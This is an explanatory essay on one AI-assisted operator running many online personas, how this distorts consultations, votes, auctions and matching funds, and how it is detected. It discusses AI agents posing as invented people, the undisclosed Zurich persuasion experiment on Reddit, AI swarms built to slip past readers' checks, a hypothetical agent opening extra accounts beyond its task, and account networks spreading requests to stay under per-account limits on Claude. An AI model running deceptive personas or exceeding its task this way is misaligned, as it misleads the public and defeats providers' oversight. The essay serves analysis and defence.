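# One AI System Behind Many Online Personas: Rules and Detection

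## What it means for one system to run many accounts

A single person or organisation can run many online accounts and present each one as a different individual. People did this long before artificial intelligence, usually to make an opinion look more popular than it was or to get round a website's limit per user. Large language models, the AI systems that write text on request, have removed most of the labour. One model can give every account its own biography, opinions and writing style, and can answer whoever replies. It is hard to tell these accounts from a crowd of real people, many of whom now write with the same AI tools.

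In a hypothetical case, a town council invites online comments on a plan to build a block of flats on a car park. The owner of the shop next door objects through forty accounts, using one language model to write each account's comments as a different character. One poses as a retired nurse worried about ambulance access, another as a father who parks there on the school run. The characters disagree about details and sometimes answer each other. A councillor reading the page would think that forty worried residents had objected.

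### Model, agent, operator, account, persona

The model is the trained system that produces the text. The company that offers it, the model provider, may have millions of other customers. An agent is software that uses a model to act over many steps, such as registering on a site, reading the replies and posting again. The same agent can use different models. For example, OpenClaw, a free program, works with models from Anthropic, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several other developers, according to *Agents Unleashed*.

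An account is an entry with a login in the website's records. A persona is the identity the account presents, such as the retired nurse. The operator is the person or organisation that directs the accounts, or the agent itself if it acts without direction. So the planning page has one model, one operator, forty accounts and forty personas.

Common control means that one operator controls several accounts. An investigator has to prove this, which is separate from identifying the operator. When Facebook (2018) removed 32 pages and accounts that July, it did not say who was behind them. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, wrote that the company did not need a confident answer to enforce its rules. Similarly, the council can discount thirty-nine of the objections without learning about the shopkeeper.

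### Four arrangements

The shopkeeper's arrangement, one operator with many personas, is the simplest. A team at the University of Zurich did the same on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Its undisclosed AI-written accounts were active from November 2024 to March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments. The personas described in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The team was the operator because it set up the accounts and chose their purpose, even though it wrote none of the comments itself.

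An agent can also open accounts itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz said he had directed his agent to register a million users on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Nagli was the operator because he gave the order. But suppose someone asks an agent to gather support for a petition and then leaves it alone, and the agent decides to open more accounts to get more signatures. Those accounts are still under common control, but the operator is the agent, since it alone directed them. A rule has to specify whether the person who set the task should be held responsible for them.

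Several operators may share one agent platform. On Moltbook, for example, Wiz estimated that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) report. These people are separate operators even though they share a site, but anyone who runs a fleet of agents has common control of that fleet. The average is a poor guide to the size of individual fleets. If the total included Nagli's million registrations, everyone else had about 30 agents each on average. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, but this does not affect who controlled it.

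A shared platform can still become a single point of control, but only if someone actually uses it to steer the accounts. Fortune reported that Nagli gained enough access to edit any existing post on Moltbook. Someone who used that access to rewrite everybody's posts would have been operating all the accounts at once.

Finally, many unrelated people may use the same model. Suppose that instead of the shopkeeper, forty real residents each told the same chatbot that they opposed the flats because of the traffic. Their letters would probably share openings, pet phrases and the order of the arguments, since one model had answered forty nearly identical requests. A clerk comparing the letters might well conclude that one person had sent them all. But each resident decided to object and could have decided otherwise, so a council that threw out thirty-nine letters as duplicates would be ignoring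 thirty-nine people's objections.

These residents may not be fully independent either, because the model may have nudged them all towards the same argument. That would be a reason to worry about how models influence opinion, but it would not put the residents' accounts under anyone else's control. Dissimilar comments are also weak evidence that accounts are run separately, because one operator can use several models to produce comments that look nothing alike.

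People also converge without any AI. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point to viral trends and hashtags, where users who have never been in contact do the same thing at the same time. They define "coordinated behaviour" as exceptional similarity in what accounts do, and distinguish it from coordination that is also inauthentic. They apply only the first label to the tweets they studied from the 2019 British election, because they could not tell from the data whether the accounts were authentic.

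### A test for when many accounts are a problem

Many people have several accounts, and most of them do no harm. The shopkeeper's forty accounts are objectionable because they meet all three parts of a test: one operator controls them, the operator conceals this, and other people rely on the accounts being independent of each other. People rely on independence wherever the number of people matters, as in a poll, a set of reviews or a limit of one free trial per customer. They also rely on it in a debate when they take many voices as a sign of wide support.

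Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy is similar. Its rules apply to each person rather than each account, and editors may not use several accounts in one discussion in a way that suggests they are several people.

There is some evidence that people who hide the link between their accounts also tend to use them in the same setting. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied nine discussion communities, including the comment sections of CNN and Breitbart. They defined a sockpuppet broadly, as any account whose owner has another one, and found two kinds of owner. Some used clearly different display names and passed as separate people. Their accounts tended to appear in the same discussions, and other users and moderators were more likely to downvote, report or delete their posts. Other owners did little to hide the link, tended to keep their accounts in separate discussions,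 and wrote longer and more readable posts.

In 30% of the pairs, one account supported the other, and the supporting accounts tended to be disguised. In another 10%, one account attacked the other, and disguise was no more common than usual. Kumar and colleagues infer that deception matters to these owners mainly when they want to create an illusion of agreement. Because so many of the accounts in their data were harmless, "sockpuppet" is better reserved for an account whose operator hides that it also controls others in the same setting.

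Company bots that carry a clear label do not meet the test. An electricity supplier might run forty help accounts, one for each region, all on the same model. The accounts are under common control, but the supplier does not hide it. Under Wikipedia's rules, bot accounts should similarly be clearly linked to their owners. But the people relying on the accounts have to see the label, so a line in the supplier's terms of service would not be enough. If the same forty accounts praised the company's prices under human names, they would meet the test.

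Pseudonyms kept for safety are a harder case because their purpose is concealment. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may keep one account for family and another, under an invented name, for everything else. She controls both and hides the link. This is acceptable as long as the accounts stay out of the same conversations, because then nobody counts them as separate voices. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy makes a similar exception for editors whose work on a controversial article could cause them trouble at home or at their job. They need not link the accounts publicly, but they should avoid any overlap in topic, because even harmless copy-editing from both accounts can look like sockpuppetry. A rule requiring everyone to disclose every account would do the most harm to people who need pseudonyms for safety.

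Separate work and private accounts are usually acceptable because readers don't count them as independent opinions. A teacher might use one account for school and another for football, each with its own audience. But if a council planner defends a block of flats from his office account and then agrees with himself as "a local dad", readers may count one person's opinion as two. The definition therefore covers as few as two accounts, though using more makes the harm worse.

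Open campaigning falls outside the test because there is no common control. If a residents' association emails its members a template letter and forty of them post it, the association has organised forty identical posts, but each member was free to ignore the email. Shannon McGregor, a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". Some communities restrict it anyway. Wikipedia, for example, forbids recruiting friends to sway a decision, and showing a breach of that rule requires proof of recruitment, not of common control.

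Undisclosed academic experiments get no exemption for good motives. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces an explanation in which the Zurich researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university at first defended publication, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The moderators replied that they were happy to help researchers who asked beforehand. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university later said the results would stay unpublished and that it was investigating.

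That case clearly involved common control and concealment. Reliance is less obvious, because the loudest complaints were about invented identities and missing consent, which would have been just as serious with a single account. But people on such a forum weigh testimony from different lives. A member who met the abuse survivor in one thread and the shelter worker in another seemed to have heard from two witnesses, when one research team was behind both. The experiment therefore meets the test, though the test covers only part of what was wrong with it.

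### Where the terms come from

"Sockpuppet", named after the hand puppet, is a term from forums and wikis, where the typical case is one person with two accounts. "Sybil attack" comes from computer security. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur used the name, suggested by Brian Zill, for forging many identities in a network that relies on its members being distinct. The paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create", and AI now supplies that time and energy. "Coordinated inauthentic behaviour" became familiar through Facebook's 2018 takedowns as a name for networks of accounts that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Gleicher explained that the company judged behaviour rather than content because most of what such campaigns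 post is not provably false. Meta's current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, has since narrowed the term to particularly sophisticated deception built on false identities, so a shopkeeper's clumsy fake accounts might instead fall under the broader ban on inauthentic behaviour. The newest term is "AI swarm", which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) for AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memory that pursue shared aims, adapt to responses and need little human oversight.

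### How to read a detector's results

A detector of common control scores each account, or each pair of accounts, and flags those above some threshold. Suppose 1,000 accounts commented on the flats, 40 of them belong to the shopkeeper, and the detector flags 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's accounts | 30 | 10 |
| Independent residents | 20 | 940 |

Recall is the share of commonly controlled accounts that the detector finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are commonly controlled, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags, here 20 of 960, or about 2%. A vendor who quotes only the 2% for this result leaves out that two in every five flagged accounts belong to real residents.

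Precision also depends on how rare sockpuppets are. Kumar and colleagues identified 3,656 among about 2.9 million users, or roughly one in 800. At that density, if a detector had the same recall and false-positive rate as the one on the planning page, one in 23 of the accounts it flagged would be a sockpuppet. A higher threshold would usually flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the operator's accounts. Kumar and colleagues used strict criteria for their own list. Two accounts had to post from the same internet address, in the same discussion and within fifteen minutes of each other, and this had to happen in at least three discussions. They acknowledged that looser criteria might have found more sockpuppets but also produced more false positives.

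Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with one number, the ROC-AUC. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen guilty account scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Suppose two of the shopkeeper's accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three residents' accounts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The shopkeeper's account scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

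Kumar and colleagues reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 when distinguishing pairs of sockpuppets from pairs of ordinary users, but only 0.68 when judging accounts one at a time. This makes sense because common control is a relation between accounts, and a single account shows little of it. Precision can still be very low at 0.90, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how rare sockpuppets are. The study labeled accounts as sockpuppets based on shared IP addresses, so the 0.90 is weak evidence of how well the method detects operators whose accounts never shared one.

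## Manufactured consensus and how far it moves people

A resident who sees forty objections under a planning notice for new flats may conclude that the plan probably has something wrong with it, because so many people disliked it. Psychologists call this informational influence. The resident may also conclude that objecting is the normal view in the area and, if they like the flats, decide to keep quiet, which is called normative influence. Both responses are sensible if forty people made up their minds separately, but the comments are misleading if one operator wrote them all.

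The pressure to conform levels off as a group grows. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer. They gave in more often as the group grew from one actor to three, but larger groups added little, and the effect was much weaker when one actor disagreed with the others. If comment threads work the same way, a handful of accounts could exert most of the social pressure that forty would. The comparison is loose, because Asch's subjects sat in a room with the others and could see the right answer for themselves. Where opinions are tallied, each extra account still adds one to the count.

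### What forty extra accounts do to an average

Suppose 60 residents comment on the flats and 18 of them, or 30%, are in favour. The developer then adds 40 accounts of his own, all in favour, so the page shows 58 supporters out of 100. He could have got a majority with only 25 accounts, with 43 in favour and 42 against.

A councillor who knew about the common control could count the forty accounts as one person, which gives 19 in favour out of 61, or 31%. If she doesn't know, she is relying on an average in which one voice has forty times the weight of any other. Statisticians have a standard way to work out what that costs. Treat each person's opinion as a separate random draw with variance σ². The average of n equally weighted draws has variance σ²/n, so it gets steadier as people join. If the weights differ, the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square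 of their sum. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of equally weighted voices that would make an equally reliable average:

effective number of voices = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Here sixty voices have a weight of 1 and one voice has a weight of 40, so the result is 100² ÷ (60 + 40²), or about 6. The hundred comments carry about as much information as comments from six independent people. The sixty residents' comments alone would have carried ten times as much. The councillor thinks the percentage on the page has a standard error of about 5 points, but the true figure is about 20.

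Even that result understates the error in the average, because the formula treats the developer, who was certain to support the flats, as one more resident picked at random who might have opposed them. If the true share of support is p, the page will show 0.6p + 0.4 on average, so even unanimous opposition would look like 40% support. In the example, the page overstates support by 28 points. More comments from real residents would reduce this bias, but the developer can add accounts too.

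### The argument about AI swarms

Readers can defend themselves against fake personas by checking an account's history, noticing repeated wording, or asking a question that a script could not answer. Schroeder and colleagues argue that an AI swarm gets past all of these defences. Its agents have lasting identities and shared aims, can adapt, and need little oversight. They also vary their tone and content and can work across several platforms. A persona with two years of posts about the local football club and its own view on parking would pass checks that used to catch copy-and-paste bots. A reader who looked the persona up on another site might find it there too.

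The main harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is a synthetic consensus. Personas plant a claim in communities that rarely talk to each other, and they like one another's posts until the claim seems to have support on all sides. People then adjust their views to what their peers appear to think, more than to the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues add that this damages the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's pooled judgements to beat an expert's, because pooling only works well if people judge independently.

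This second loss affects the genuine comments too. Residents who have read the developer's forty comments are no longer independent of him or of each other, and even slight dependence makes their average opinion much less informative. If the opinions of n people have an average correlation of r, their average is as informative as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. For sixty residents and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 15 independent opinions.

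Schroeder and colleagues also describe several harms that depend less on people believing the manufactured consensus. Swarms could feed each community its own version of events and so keep groups apart. They could send a politician or journalist masses of abuse that looks spontaneous until the target leaves public life. They could fill the web with text that is later used to train AI models. People who suspect that much of what they read is fake might retreat into private groups, or trust only celebrities and accounts with many followers. At the extreme, steady doubt about courts and electoral commissions might make postponing an election seem acceptable.

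They call these pathways "conditional claims that may materialize", chiefly on platforms that reward engagement and coordinated messaging and do little to establish where content comes from. They expect the loss of independence to be smaller where a platform gives people less reason to conform. They think platforms would step in before many users left, because the companies depend on engagement. They are unsure whether a shift of attention towards established outlets would be a loss for democracy or a sign of resilience.

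They state more firmly that deepfakes and fabricated news outlets have already featured in election campaigns, including those of 2024 in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and that a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" appears to publish mainly for the web crawlers that collect training data. The evidence for the latter is that the network's sites are awkward to use and few humans visit them. Neither example shows a swarm, as they define it, changing what a community believes.

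### Simulated crowds

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of AI agents trying to sway a crowd, though the crowd was simulated. They used language models to simulate 200 people, each with a profile taken from a real Reddit user that included the user's opinion on a topic and how much it had varied over time. The simulated people discussed the topic for fifty rounds, first among themselves and then with 80 more agents who always argued against the initial majority.

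| Topic | Position the 80 agents argued | Final share holding it without them | Final share with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. That is hard to reconcile with their runs without the extra agents, where capitalism ended with a larger majority in favour than any of the other three topics.

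They then varied the number of agents on the abortion topic from 5 to 160. There was no detectable effect with 5 or 20 agents, but one appeared at 40 and grew at 80 and 160. When 80 agents left after 10 rounds, opposition ended 1 point higher than it would have been without them, compared with 5.5 points higher when they stayed for 30 rounds.

Adding agents also added posts, so these results don't establish that an operator needs a critical mass of accounts. When the 80 agents posted in only one round out of eight, their effect nearly vanished. In a separate run with fifty simulated people, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. The simulated people may therefore have responded to the amount of opposing text they read, and hardly at all to the number of people who seemed to be writing it. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only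 the number of names attached to it. It would also need human subjects, because a language model playing a Reddit user may not give way to a majority as readily as a real user would.

### How persuasive one AI is

Most of the experiments on real people measure how far one AI can move one person by argument, rather than how far an apparent consensus moves them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy, and the person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a final study, the AI or a professional canvasser tried to persuade people to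 donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. People who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply to their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A persona posing as a retired nurse will not be believed for long if it answers within a second with 300 words of statistics, so an AI that has to seem human gives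 up much of the advantage it had in the experiment. However, one operator can run forty such personas, each arguing about as well as a coached elite debater.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

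Persuasion that people don't notice appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate.

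Their result applies only partly to personas. A persona in a comment thread argues openly and conceals only who is behind it, so the 1-point figure may be too low. But personas also have trouble keeping people in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their subjects for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people will talk that long with a stranger commenting on a planning notice.

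### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich's undisclosed test on r/ChangeMyView involved ordinary forum users, not paid participants. Users there award a "delta" to comments that change their view, which gives the forum a built-in measure of persuasion. A draft of the results reportedly found the AI comments three to six times as successful as those of human commenters. That would be a striking effect for accounts that nobody recognised as AI, but the results are unpublished, so outsiders have not been able to check the figure properly.

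The experiment has three limitations apart from the dispute over consent. People who post on that forum have invited persuasion, so they are unusually open to it. A reader may also defer to a supposed abuse survivor for reasons unrelated to how well an AI argues. Finally, the experiment compared ways of writing a comment and did not vary how many personas took the same side, so it provides no estimate of how much a second or a fortieth account adds. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues and of Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla don't provide one either.

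### The 2016 Russian campaign and the sceptics

The most careful measurement of a real operation dates from before chatbots were widely used. Ahead of the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the campaign and collected the posts of everyone they followed. It then compared how many Russian posts had appeared in each person's feed with how that person's views had changed.

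1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from these accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of these Republicans presumably favoured Donald Trump already.

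Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their voting. They estimated a shift in the vote of 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. For 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues and polarization, they could also rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. However, the study did not assign exposure at random. It covers only Twitter and counts posts that users could have seen, whether or not they read them.

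Schroeder and colleagues also cite this study, but they see an operation limited by its human staff, who were costly and slow and could test only a limited number of messages. They expect AI to remove those limits. That seems right for writing, but the findings of Eady and colleagues are largely about audience. The posts made up a small part of most people's feeds and mainly reached people who already agreed, and cheaper writing does not by itself change that. Schroeder and colleagues reply that agents can also map social networks and tailor their appeals to the communities they want to enter. Data from 2016 cannot settle whether that would work.

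Other sceptics also distinguish between what AI can produce and how much it changes opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of producing text.

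*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these models, but finds no evidence of the laboratory effects in the real world. In a talk that CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarizes, Jacob Shapiro similarly said that people often overstate the impact of influence campaigns, and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda. This lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt large effects than small ones, because a ten-point swing in a national election would be hard to miss, while forty personas that changed the outcome of a local consultation might never be discovered.

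### Harm without a changed mind

The sceptics mostly ask whether people change their minds or their votes. In the planning example, all sixty residents can keep their original views and the councillor will still see 58% support when the real figure is 30%. The harm depends on how she uses that number. A council that weighs the reasons people give and ignores the tally is harmed less by the forty accounts than one that counts comments for and against, though its staff still have to read them all.

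*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who tracked a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story involved a word that people had almost never used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often the two appeared together on X before and after the story came out. On average, a story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

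Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about, regardless of what they believe, and that this can work on policymakers who mistake the talk for public opinion. The 8% shows that planted stories can take up much of a conversation. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a post mocking the Cartier story would also contain the word. Storm-1516 also spread its stories through influencers, so we can't infer from the figure what many invented personas would have achieved.

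Damage to trust is harder to measure. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which left many of them doubting the election. They did not test this and relied mainly on commentary from the time. If they are right, people who exaggerate an operation's influence when they expose it add to the damage.

Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome exposure because it causes confusion, and that people can discredit a real opponent by falsely calling them a bot. Once the developer's accounts are exposed, a real retired nurse who likes the flats may have trouble convincing anyone that she is real.

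## How extra accounts defeat limits, votes and matching funds

When a system grants votes or quotas per account, an operator's total grows with the number of accounts, whereas the social pressure of a comment thread may level off after a few voices. Forty accounts can cast forty votes in an online poll, take forty free trials, or send a service forty times as many requests as one customer is allowed. If each account is worth v to its operator and costs k to open and run, n accounts yield a net gain of n(v − k), so an operator who finds a second account worth opening will usually want a thousandth too.

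### Why it is hard to check that accounts are distinct

Limiting each person to one account is the obvious defence, but a large system needs help from an outside authority to do it, as Douceur showed in 2002. He imagined a network of computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. Each honest participant presents one identity, and a dishonest one may present several. The network otherwise favours the defenders because every message arrives and nobody can steal someone else's identity.

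A participant can check whether a newcomer is genuine by asking a trusted authority, testing the newcomer, or relying on others it has already accepted. Douceur examines what the last two methods can achieve when there is no trusted authority.

A test has to be something that one computer could not do for two identities, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an operator with 500 times as much computing power can pass as 500 participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, because otherwise a single cheap laptop could solve puzzles for one identity after another indefinitely. Tests of storage partly avoid this problem, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of a large file. But honest participants must then give up most of their disk space for as long as they remain members.

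Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like, and so can one operator with enough computing power to pass the entry test three times. Even an operator with one ordinary computer can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. With sixty honest members, the operator can present a different identity to each group of three and get twenty identities accepted. A network that could tolerate a third of its identities being dishonest would then tolerate only one dishonest participant in sixty.

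Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review of 90 papers, found no general solution. The most common proposal was still some kind of resource test.

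Most websites are run by a company, but it can't fully supply the missing authority because it has never met its users and usually relies on evidence from someone else. A site that asks for a phone number, for example, relies on phone companies to make a second number inconvenient to get. Douceur warned that this kind of protection can disappear when the outside organization changes something for its own reasons. His example was a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the central body that assigns those addresses.

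His result concerns the moment of admission. It does not rule out noticing later that accounts behave as if one operator ran them.

### Rules under which false names gain nothing

If designers can't prevent extra accounts, they could try to make them useless. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call a procedure "false-name-proof" if each participant does best by stating their true preferences under a single name, whatever the others do.

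They tested this idea on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design for selling several goods at once. The auction gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. When each bidder uses only one name, nobody can gain by lying about how much they value the goods.

Suppose two goods are for sale. Ann values each at $7, so both are worth $14 to her. Ben has no use for one alone but would pay $12 for the pair. Ann wins both goods and pays $12, because her bid deprives Ben of a pair worth $12 to him.

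Now Ann enters as two people who each bid $7 for one good, and both identities win. If her first identity had not bid, Ben would have won and the other bidders would have received $12 of value in total. Because it did bid, they receive only the $7 of value that goes to her second identity. The first identity therefore pays the $5 difference, and the second pays $5 by the same calculation. Ann gets both goods for $10 instead of $12.

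A cleverer pricing rule would not solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most. The same figures show why:

1. Suppose an auction has both properties, and two separate people each want one good for $7 while Ben wants the pair for $12. The two must win. Either would also have won with a bid just above $5, so the auction can't charge them more than about $5 each. If it did, they would do better to bid less.
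2. Ann, who values each good at $7, could pose as those two people. To leave her no reason to, the auction must charge her no more than about $10 for both.
3. Now suppose Ann values each good at only $5.50, or $11 for the pair. Ben should win. But if she claims to value them at $7 each, she wins both for about $10 and comes out a dollar ahead. So lying pays, which contradicts the assumption.

To resist false-name bids, an auction designer in practice has to give up the guarantee that the goods go to the bidders who value them most. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents an auction that resists false names but gives up this guarantee. In simulations, it could still produce more total value than the crude method of always selling everything as one bundle.

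The sacrifice isn't always necessary. The problem above arises because Ben wants both items or neither. Yokoo and colleagues showed that the standard auction is already false-name-proof in some simpler settings, such as a sale of identical items in which each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the last.

### Quadratic funding

Matching funds can be far more exposed. Under an ordinary one-to-one match, a fund adds a dollar for every dollar that donors give. Quadratic funding instead rewards projects for having many donors. It sets a project's total by adding up the square roots of the gifts and squaring the result:

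total = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)²

The fund pays the difference between this total and what donors gave. If one person gives $100, the total is (√100)² = $100, and the fund adds nothing. If a hundred people give $1 each, the total is (100 × √1)² = $10,000, and the fund adds $9,900. The idea is that a hundred small gifts are better evidence of a widely useful project than one large gift.

The formula counts accounts, though, so one person who gives $1 from each of a hundred accounts also produces $10,000. In general, a gift of G split equally among n accounts produces

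(n × √(G/n))² = nG

Each additional account adds the full value of the original gift. An operator who also runs the project gets the money back.

Other projects may bear the loss. Suppose the fund has only $9,900 to distribute and scales down every match in proportion. An honest project has a hundred donors who give $1 each, and a rival has one backer who gives $100. The honest project should receive the entire fund, but if the rival's backer splits the gift among a hundred accounts, the two projects look identical and get $4,950 each.

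A one-to-one match would be immune to extra accounts, because $100 attracts $100 however the donor divides it. But it would also treat one rich donor the same as a hundred modest donors who give the same total, which quadratic funding is designed to avoid. Much like the auctioneer, the organisers must choose between the property they wanted and a rule that extra accounts can't exploit.

### Request limits and the Claude account networks

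AI companies limit how much each customer can use their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described several networks of accounts built to get round such controls. These accounts deceive the model provider rather than readers, because the provider relies on them being separate customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged purpose was distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic objected because the three were using its model covertly and against its terms. It also does not sell Claude in China, so the companies would have had to disguise even a single account.

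Much of the access came through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Individual requests, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, often looked harmless. The pattern became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts.

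AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports further figures from a June letter to two US senators, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives others. The average number of exchanges per account per day varies widely. These averages assume that the operator spread the work evenly.

| Alleged operator and period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
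|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

If the provider investigated every account that sent more than 100 exchanges a day, it would notice Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day. Moonshot's accounts would stay far below the threshold, although together they sent almost 30,000 exchanges a day. To catch them, the provider would have to lower the threshold to about five, and it would then also investigate anyone who asked a chatbot for help with a long email. If Moonshot had known about the threshold of 100, it could have sent eighteen times as many exchanges from the same accounts without crossing it.

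A limit per account still has some effect, because it determines how many accounts an operator needs. With a cap of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, but the proxy service in the February report already ran more than 20,000.

Moonshot's network would also be hard to detect from the text of the requests. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded questions from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers. If so, many real people wrote the questions for unrelated reasons, but the accounts were still under common control because someone other than those customers chose which account sent each question.

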